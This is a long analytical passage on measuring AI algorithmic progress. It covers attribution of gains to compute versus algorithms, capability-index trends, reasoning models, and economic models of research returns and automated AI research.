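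Suppose that an old model has an error of 6. More compute alone would cut it to 3, better algorithms alone would cut it to 4, and both together cut it to 2. The order now matters:

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Algorithms first | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Average | 2.5 (62.5%) | 1.5 (37.5%) |

The averages are the Shapley values. Ho and colleagues considered four factors (parameters, text, and how efficiently models use each), so there were 24 possible orders.

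The shares vary with the models compared. Scaling accounts for an estimated 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, and 95% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 a year later. The formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year, so it almost inevitably attributes little to them in a single year when models grew enormously. Algorithms account for only 21% of the improvement from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 Transformer, although the most important change of architecture happened between them, because the formula spreads the benefit of that change over all the years studied.

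A small share for algorithms is therefore poor evidence that algorithmic progress was running out. If developers buy chips faster than before, the algorithms' share falls even when algorithms improve as quickly as ever. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu compared AlexNet with several later networks and attributed 41–71% of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues looked for a slowdown in algorithmic progress in language models after the Transformer and found no clear one. The estimated rate was slightly faster from 2018, but they had too little data to detect a modest change.

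The division also treats compute and algorithms as more separate than they are. Developers might never have used so much compute if the Transformer hadn't made good use of it, so some of the credit for scaling may belong to the Transformer. Ho and colleagues accept that their estimate may therefore understate the Transformer's importance.

### Later and higher estimates

Newer models are hard to compare with old ones because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They fitted a capability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal and more when its capability is higher. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each.

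Ho and colleagues then needed to know how much extra compute improves capability, which mattered so much in the invented example. They measured this within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average implied that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. But the first generation alone implied a factor of 5, the second 4, and Llama 3.1 as much as 20. They distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

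Other methods gave different answers for the same models. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20 a year. Fixed-capability comparisons ranged from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. Estimating the value of compute from all the models, instead of from families with a common recipe, reduced the rate to 2.7. That estimate is probably too low, because models with more compute also tended to have better software, which makes compute look more valuable than it is.

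A review for Epoch AI, written by a co-author of both Ho papers, reports two more estimates from 2025. Aaron Scher compared models at fixed capability and found a median factor of 16 a year, though his overall guess was 20. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used a statistical model and estimated a factor of 3 a year.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
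| Hernandez and Brown, vision | Fixed score | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, vision | Fitted formula | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted formula | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted formula, Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed capability | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
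| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted formula | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |

The 2024 interval is probably too narrow. In the review, recalculating it with newer data widens it to 1.5 to 64 and leaves the central estimate nearly unchanged at 3.

The higher figures from 2025 could mean that progress has sped up, but they include some of the gains from post-training, whereas the 2024 study measured loss after pre-training. None of the studies covers post-training properly, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. The review's best guess, which allows for post-training and the efficiency gains from reasoning models, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

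Its author is uneasy about what such a rate implies. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, although the two designs aren't very different. The controlled tests found much slower progress, about 1.6-fold a year, which compounds to 17-fold over six years. A sixfold yearly gain would compound to about 47,000-fold. Better data and post-training, along with architectural gains that grow with compute, may explain part of the gap, but so could errors in the statistical estimates.

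### Sources of error

Some of the errors come from having few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. That rate is implausible, but less obvious accidents of timing can affect any trend fitted to a handful of models.

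Whitfill has raised a more basic objection to the 2024 study. The study's formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. In the invented example, the larger model from 2020 might have scored 54 instead of 50 because its developer also had cleaner data. The formula would attribute the extra four points to compute and underestimate software progress, at 1.4 a year instead of 4. If the developer with less compute had the better software, the formula would overestimate software progress. Adding more models won't remove this bias if software quality and compute budgets remain linked.

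According to the Epoch AI review, Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. If this refers to the exponential rate, the compute requirement would halve only about every six years. The review's author calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. The 2025 study partly avoids the problem by estimating the value of compute within a model family, where one developer made all the models. But three Llama families gave very different values, and other developers' models may respond to compute differently.

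The effects of time and compute are also hard to separate because compute grew over time. In the invented example, someone who saw only the 2020 model with a score of 40 and the 2022 model with a score of 72 couldn't tell whether compute or software contributed more to the gain. Any combination in which a tenfold increase in compute and a year of software progress add up to 16 points would fit. Real datasets contain more variation than this, but often not enough to separate the two effects.

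Developers may also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, which would make software progress look faster than it is on real work. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores with ones on which they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were higher on the first group by two to three months' worth of progress, but chance could easily explain a difference this small. This is mildly reassuring, though the test wouldn't detect preparation for a whole type of question, such as competition mathematics, if both groups contained similar questions.

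Finally, the training compute figure for a distilled model usually omits the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, so the saving looks like software progress. The 2025 study excluded models known to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose distillation. Including the known distilled models lowered the central estimate only slightly, from 6 to 5.

### Amodei's estimate and double counting

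Developers can measure their own improvements directly, so Amodei's guess of about 4x a year could be better informed than any of these studies. He started from the 1.68x a year that his former team at OpenAI published in 2020, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. He thought the pace had probably increased since then, and said the earlier figure left out hardware and how efficiently models run on it. He didn't break down his estimate or give a range, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has a commercial interest in how people see the company's progress.

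In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes doubts Amodei's figure. He reads it as implying a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years of work on Transformers, far more than the improvements he can identify. Some readers replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate, with slower progress earlier. Byrnes thinks this explains little of the gap, and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice.

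One case is his imagined company, which buys more chips and whose engineers then bring utilisation back from 40% to 60%. If it has doubled its chips, it now does twice as much useful arithmetic. But if it records a 1.5-fold gain from the engineering and a twofold gain from the chips, multiplying them gives a threefold gain. A saving can also be counted twice when a new chip handles less precise numbers faster and engineers adapt the training method to use them. It might appear once as an algorithmic improvement and again as cheaper hardware.

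The engineering in both cases is real and may be essential, so Amodei could reasonably count it among his company's achievements. The error arises only when someone multiplies his factor of 4 a year by a separate figure for compute growth that already includes the same gains. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training language models, so Byrnes's explanation is a guess about how Amodei counts, which only Anthropic's internal records could settle.

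### What a trend can say about a ceiling

Despite their problems, these estimates make it unlikely that software progress had stopped by 2025. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability at a fixed level of training compute rose by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On that estimate, slightly over half of the improvement would have happened without any growth in training compute.

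The compute needed to reach an old score is weaker evidence about a ceiling on what the best models can do, because it can keep falling after the best score has stopped rising. If no network had ever beaten AlexNet, researchers could still have found ways to match it with 44 times less compute.

The formulas fitted to these data mostly assume steady exponential progress, so they produce a smooth curve even if the improvements came in bursts, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest they did. A smooth trend therefore doesn't show that many discoveries caused it.

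A field's efficiency could double every year for six years in at least two ways. Researchers could make a new discovery each year that halves the compute required. Or they could make a single discovery at the start whose advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, while compute grows tenfold each year. Either way, the gain is 64-fold, and a line fitted to the results would look the same. But progress would stop in the first case when researchers run out of discoveries, and in the second when compute stops growing. Extending the historical trend assumes that discoveries or compute growth will continue, and the published scores don't show which one the trend depends on.

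## The record of capabilities: steady trend or jumps

The timing of improvements is another clue to what drives them. Steady gains would fit growing compute and small refinements, occasional jumps would fit rare breakthroughs, and a plateau despite growing compute would fit a hard limit.

### One scale for many tests

No single benchmark stays difficult long enough to show whether capabilities rose steadily or in jumps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a measure that combines nearly 40 benchmarks and builds on the Rosetta Stone study by Ho, Denain and colleagues. The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them.

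Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve to convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, so steady growth in the index can look abrupt on any one test. Suppose each extra point multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 1.3, and the index rises by 14 points a year. The odds then grow about 39-fold a year, and a score of 2.5% would become 50% after one year and 97.5% after two.

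| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score rose unevenly at first. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points in February 2024. At that point, scores appeared to have plateaued. OpenAI's o1 then beat the previous record by 6 points in December 2024. The next eleven records, up to Claude Fable 5, each added between 0.3 and 3.2 points.

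Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the records from September 2024 to June 2026. The line reaches about 165 at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, so Astra's 167 was slightly above the trend. It reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists as the model's replacement.

### The speed-up in 2024

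Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. The estimate is based on only 17 record scores. The 90% interval for the later rate is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate, and the interval for the date of the change is March 2023 to August 2024.

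Epoch AI found that a line with one bend fitted better than a straight line in 80–90% of random resamples, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity. It did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth, so the acceleration may have been gradual. It also required the two segments to meet, so the fitted line could not show a sudden jump. A jump in late 2024 might appear as an earlier bend.

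A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for jumps. It fitted eight types of curve to early results and compared how well each predicted later ones. It did this for four measures: the index, a combined mathematics score, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

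Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the study did not establish a single growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

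There are also signs of a more recent speed-up at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress there had about doubled, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the index. The estimate includes unreleased models, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

### What changed with o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024. Like earlier chatbots, it started from a pre-trained model. OpenAI then trained it on examples of step-by-step reasoning and used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. A model trained this way can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and can switch approaches when it detects an error.

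Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, the likely starting point for o1, would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. For example, suppose ten times the compute triples the odds of a correct answer. A reasoning model that raises the score from 50% to 75% also triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, so the improvement is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

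On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9. Ho and Berg found similar gains for other OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a central estimate of 10 times and a range of 1 to 100. The actual increase in training compute was probably under 20%.

They suggest that the gain may be larger than the Transformer's, at least on these tests. The comparison depends on the estimate of the Transformer's gain, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put at 7.2 and Gundlach and colleagues at 352.

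The estimate of 10 is rough. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and some of the test questions may have been in the training data. Their curve also attributes gains from better pre-training methods to compute, which could lead them to underestimate the gain from reasoning.

The gains were widespread but uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped a great deal with competition mathematics but barely helped with writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Mathematical answers are easier to check, which probably explains part of the difference, but reasoning models also did well on a test of creative, open-ended answers.

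### Better training or longer answers?

Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that training has made them better at using a given amount of compute. Ho and Berg tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on. They attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer thinking, so a tenfold gain would be the product of two roughly threefold gains.

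Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, pointed out that some of the gain this split attributes to training came from longer answers. Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its presumed starting point.

Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a line through them. He then measured how far the older model fell below that line at its own answer length. He counted this gap as the gain from training and the rest of the improvement as the gain from longer answers:

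| Test | Points from training | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, but Ord found that longer answers still accounted for most of the gain when using S-shaped curves. A bigger problem is that the two gains depend on each other. Reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens. The older model would probably not have gained 28 points just by writing more, so attributing those points entirely to length understates the effect of training.

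Ord's result matters most for cost. A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. If each further improvement needs answers ten times as long, the method would still work, but its returns would diminish so steeply that the expense could hold back progress even without a hard limit.

### A breakthrough, or old ideas at a new scale?

Reasoning models look like a breakthrough because they opened a new way to use compute, and their scores on the index support this reading. On the day OpenAI released the full o1, the trend for ordinary models was at about 134, and o1 scored more than 8 points higher. Ordinary models had been gaining about 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have since gained about 14.

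Alternatively, old ideas may have started to work because the models were finally good enough. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and by 2022 researchers knew that language models solve more problems when asked to work step by step. But reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 10% of the time has an 81% chance. Better pre-training can therefore make reinforcement learning work where it previously failed, without any new idea.

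Two pieces of evidence favour this alternative. Khatri and colleagues found that performance under reinforcement learning levelled off much higher when the pre-trained model was stronger. And by the end of February 2025, less than six months after OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released their own. A method that depended on a deep and unfamiliar insight would probably have taken longer to copy, although knowing that it worked must have helped the other companies.

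Both accounts may be partly right. Someone had to find a recipe that worked, and that recipe might have failed on the models of 2020. If so, reasoning training resembles the Transformer in being a change of method whose value depends on scale. Reasoning training supports premise 4 to the extent that ordinary pre-training would not have produced the same gains at an affordable price. But it also suggests that scaling helps make breakthroughs possible, so a field can move past an apparent limit without a wholly new idea.

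After the initial jump, progress looked more like ordinary scaling. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the last by a similar amount in competitive programming and mathematics. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and the increase from o1-preview to o1 may have been about as large.

### GPT-4.5 and the claim that scaling had ended

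In late 2024, several news outlets reported that larger pre-training runs were no longer giving AI companies the returns they wanted. Many people took the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as confirmation. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that he thought OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how this also fed doubts about scaling within AI companies.

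GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the index, the highest of any model without reasoning training up to then and 2 points above the trend for such models. Larger pre-training was still improving models. But o1, which was trained to reason, had scored 142.7 two months earlier and had probably needed little more training compute than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was disappointing mainly because reasoning training had already produced a better score with less compute.

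People may also have expected too much of GPT-4.5, which used only about 10 times as much compute as GPT-4. Earlier numbered GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Even if the scaling law held perfectly, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 should have been smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

OpenAI then used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. You attributed this to limited chips and a more efficient alternative, although it looked like further evidence that scaling was over. Another hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP and occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and customers. Reasoning training offered a similar improvement with much less compute. You did not expect a pre-training run of that size before 2027.

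The claim that scaling had ended was therefore only partly true. Bigger pre-training runs still improved models, but in 2025 they were a poor use of scarce chips. Ord accepts that the scaling laws may still hold. He argues only that adding chips to pre-training has brought fewer practical benefits since GPT-4 than the industry expected. The later record doesn't settle whether those benefits will return, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

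In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* gave a similar warning about reasoning models. Compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every few months, but that growth would have to slow once reasoning made up most of the training budget, perhaps within a year, and progress might then slow too. The best index score still rose by 15 points between June 2025 and June 2026, about as fast as before. Either the compute constraint arrived later than expected or other improvements made up for it.

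### Two tests that did not stay hard

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest ones for at least several years. Epoch AI added an even harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. The best model at first solved about 5% of it, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet.

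By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on Tier 4 in September. These results fit a fairly steady rise in general capability, though they also look like a sudden breakthrough in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 on the capability index and solved less than 10% of Tier 4, GPT-5.5 scored 159 and solved about 75%, and Fable 5 scored 162 and solved 88%.

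Part of FrontierMath's early difficulty came from faulty problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all the problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. On the original version, a model might have lost marks for correct answers. Such errors can make scores level off below 100% in a way that looks like a limit of the models.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments by acting in them, without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

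All three scores are for the models with a standard harness, the program that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features, and the score rose to 99.9%.

Context management deals with the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. According to OpenAI, when a long session in its coding tool Codex filled the available space, the model used to compress it into a summary and could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. Astra now keeps notes as it works and can search the earlier text for anything missing from them. In a game, a record like this could keep a model from repeating moves it had already found useless.

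The model therefore went from failing to earn more than a third of the marks to earning almost all of them, without any change to its parameters or any more training compute. A researcher who saw only the standard result might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the remaining rules, when it mostly needed a better way to remember them. The 99.9% isn't comparable with the 0.50% from March, though, because earlier models might also have done better with a harness suited to them.

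### How unusual are large jumps?

Other technologies offer a rough base rate for sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for jumps in 37 technological trends and measured each by how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at that rate.

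A jump in a record doesn't prove that someone had a new idea. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any ship before it, but its builders mostly applied known methods on an unprecedented scale. Atomic bombs, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, did rely on new physics. Large jumps are probably rarer than the count in the AI Impacts study suggests, because AI Impacts was looking for trends that might contain them.

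By this measure, the arrival of o1 was a small jump. It scored 8 points above the trend for ordinary models, which equals a little over a year of their progress. The measure makes jumps look smaller in a field that is already moving fast, and a year's progress in AI may matter more than a century's progress in shipbuilding. Still, the index shows a moderate jump followed by faster and fairly regular growth, with no jump comparable to the atomic bomb.

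### What the scores leave out

High scores don't guarantee reliability. METR's usual time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in many jobs. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. A model could therefore improve a lot on short questions and still need constant supervision.

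Most benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can mark, which reinforcement learning improves most easily. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in mathematics and programming and may not extend to other tasks. In July 2026, when scores on ARC-AGI-3 were rising quickly, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, in which models struggled to learn from their own experience. Success at one kind of unfamiliar game therefore doesn't establish a general ability to learn.

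Even real improvements may not matter for everyday use. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi finds Claude Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for long or difficult tasks. Someone who mainly asks easy questions could see no progress between two models that differ greatly on hard ones.

The scores also don't show what caused an improvement. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer answers and visible reasoning steps within a few months of each other, so the acceleration can't be attributed to any one of them. Epoch AI's review of software progress notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely reason than algorithms that work better at scale. Companies also spent more and more on research throughout this period, so the index might have risen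 steadily only because they put in more effort each year.

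## Economic models of research effort and automated research

Other industries have also kept up steady progress by increasing their effort each year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves. Across the industries, products and firms they studied, research effort rose substantially while productivity per researcher fell sharply. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

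Chips therefore fit premise 2 of the ceiling argument but not premise 3. Each researcher contributed less and less for decades, but progress continued because companies kept hiring more of them. The same may be true of AI. If so, further progress depends on how fast the required effort rises and whether people or AI systems can supply it.

### The research production function

Economists describe this relationship with a research production function, a formula that connects the inputs of research to the rate of progress. For AI, the inputs are research labour and the compute used for experiments, and the output is software progress. A common version is:

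rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency reached so far, R is research effort (labour and experiments combined) and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many people working at the same time achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.

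The returns parameter r equals λ ÷ β. Doubling cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort put in so far, multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, efficiency doubles too. If r is 2 it quadruples, and if r is 0.5 it rises by only 41%. When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r can be calculated from the two rates:

r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of cumulative effort)

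Suppose that cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. This is close to the growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts at a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 a year. If efficiency triples every year, as some of the statistical studies estimate, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 1.2. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, as the NanoGPT speedrun suggests for small models at a fixed target, r is about 0.5.

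Even the lower value, r = 0.5, doesn't imply a ceiling. At that value, efficiency doubles whenever total work quadruples, so a constant staff that had been working for 10 years would need another 30 years for the next doubling and 120 for the one after that. If each doubling adds the same amount of capability, the yearly gains keep shrinking but their total has no limit. This doesn't rule out a ceiling, though, because the formula assumes that r stays constant, which excludes the possibility that ideas run out.

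### Why a return of one matters

The value of r becomes critical if AI systems do the research themselves. Suppose that they can fully replace human researchers, that the number of chips is fixed, and that a doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the previous one, but the workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2^r. Leaving aside duplicated work, each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next ones take:

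| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates without any more chips or people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. With r at 1.2, the waiting times add up to just under eight years, after which the formula predicts infinite efficiency, so it must stop being accurate before then. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

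A high r has no such effect when the product can't do research. Chip density doubled about 20 times in forty years, a roughly millionfold increase, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. The ratio of those doublings gives an r of nearly 5, but people still had to design each new chip.

Estimates for software fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli collects several from earlier studies:

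| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The chess figure comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil and colleagues, whose best data were on chess. For programs that solve linear optimisation problems, their 90% interval ran from 0.25 to 3.10. They warn that dividing one growth rate by another, as in the example above, probably overestimates the returns in chess by a lot.

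The estimates for language models mostly assume that efficiency triples every year. Epoch AI's review of software progress gives a higher best guess, a factor of 10 a year, which would increase r several-fold. At that rate, with research effort growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, r would be 2.5. But the review describes the existing estimates as badly flawed, because the gains they attribute to research effort may have come from growth in training compute.

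### Can more labour replace experiments?

R combines labour and computing power for experiments, and there is a dispute about how far one can replace the other. AI systems could supply a huge amount of labour but no extra chips. More thinking might make up for this if researchers chose their experiments better or learned the same things from smaller ones. But if every promising idea still needs a test near full scale, extra researchers will end up waiting for chips.

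Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more labour can keep raising research effort even if compute is fixed. When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, however much labour is added. When σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxi drivers and taxis.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can replace some human work. Using 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data, they estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute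 leads a company to use about six times as much of it per employee.

They then tried a second model, which counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. If the largest training run grows tenfold, so does the compute needed for each of these experiments. Counted this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that labour can hardly replace large experiments.

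If the first result is right, whether AI researchers could sustain an acceleration depends on r. If the second is right, they could do so only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. But if ideas did become easier to find, a constant human workforce would also have produced accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't settle which model is better. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. It matches the figures of $1 billion and $3 billion that Epoch AI interpreted very differently, concluding that most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments. A constant ratio also means that the number of near-full-size experiments never changes, which Whitfill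 and Wu acknowledge could make their second estimate badly wrong.

The first estimate is also less certain than it looks. Whitfill and Wu report that its conclusion held in all their checks, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ was 0.89, which by their own definition makes compute and labour mild complements. Their headcounts include sales and operations staff, and they estimated many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites.

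Other evidence favors the second model but doesn't prove it. Barnett's catalogue shows researchers using more compute for each innovation, though perhaps only because they had it. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Small experiments can't replace large ones for such ideas unless researchers learn to predict which will fail. If researchers could reliably test ideas with a thousandth of the compute, they could test a thousand times as many on the same chips.

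### When improvements depend on scale

Training compute may limit software progress even if researchers can run all the experiments they want. In the controlled tests, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so some of the progress attributed to research effort in the production function may have come from larger training runs.

Forethought uses figures from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate the size of this effect. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. For models trained with a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. With effort growing 2.5-fold a year, the first rate gives an r of 1.3 and the second gives 0.7, so the correction alone moves r below the threshold. In a later essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought accepts that a correction of this size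 could plausibly block a self-sustaining acceleration.

Even 0.7 may be too high, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which a field can do only once. On the other hand, the figures come from long extrapolations and leave out most improvements in data and post-training. Epoch AI suggests that better practice environments for reinforcement learning might raise capability without larger training runs, but nobody has measured how much they could raise it.

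Cunningham and colleagues show how dependence on scale could create a real ceiling. In the usual model, capability equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T, so better algorithms always help. In their extreme alternative:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 has no effect, because the better algorithm needs a larger computer before it can help. With compute fixed, no amount of research effort could raise capability above 100 in this model. If T were also 20, the algorithm with A at 20 would give a capability of 400.

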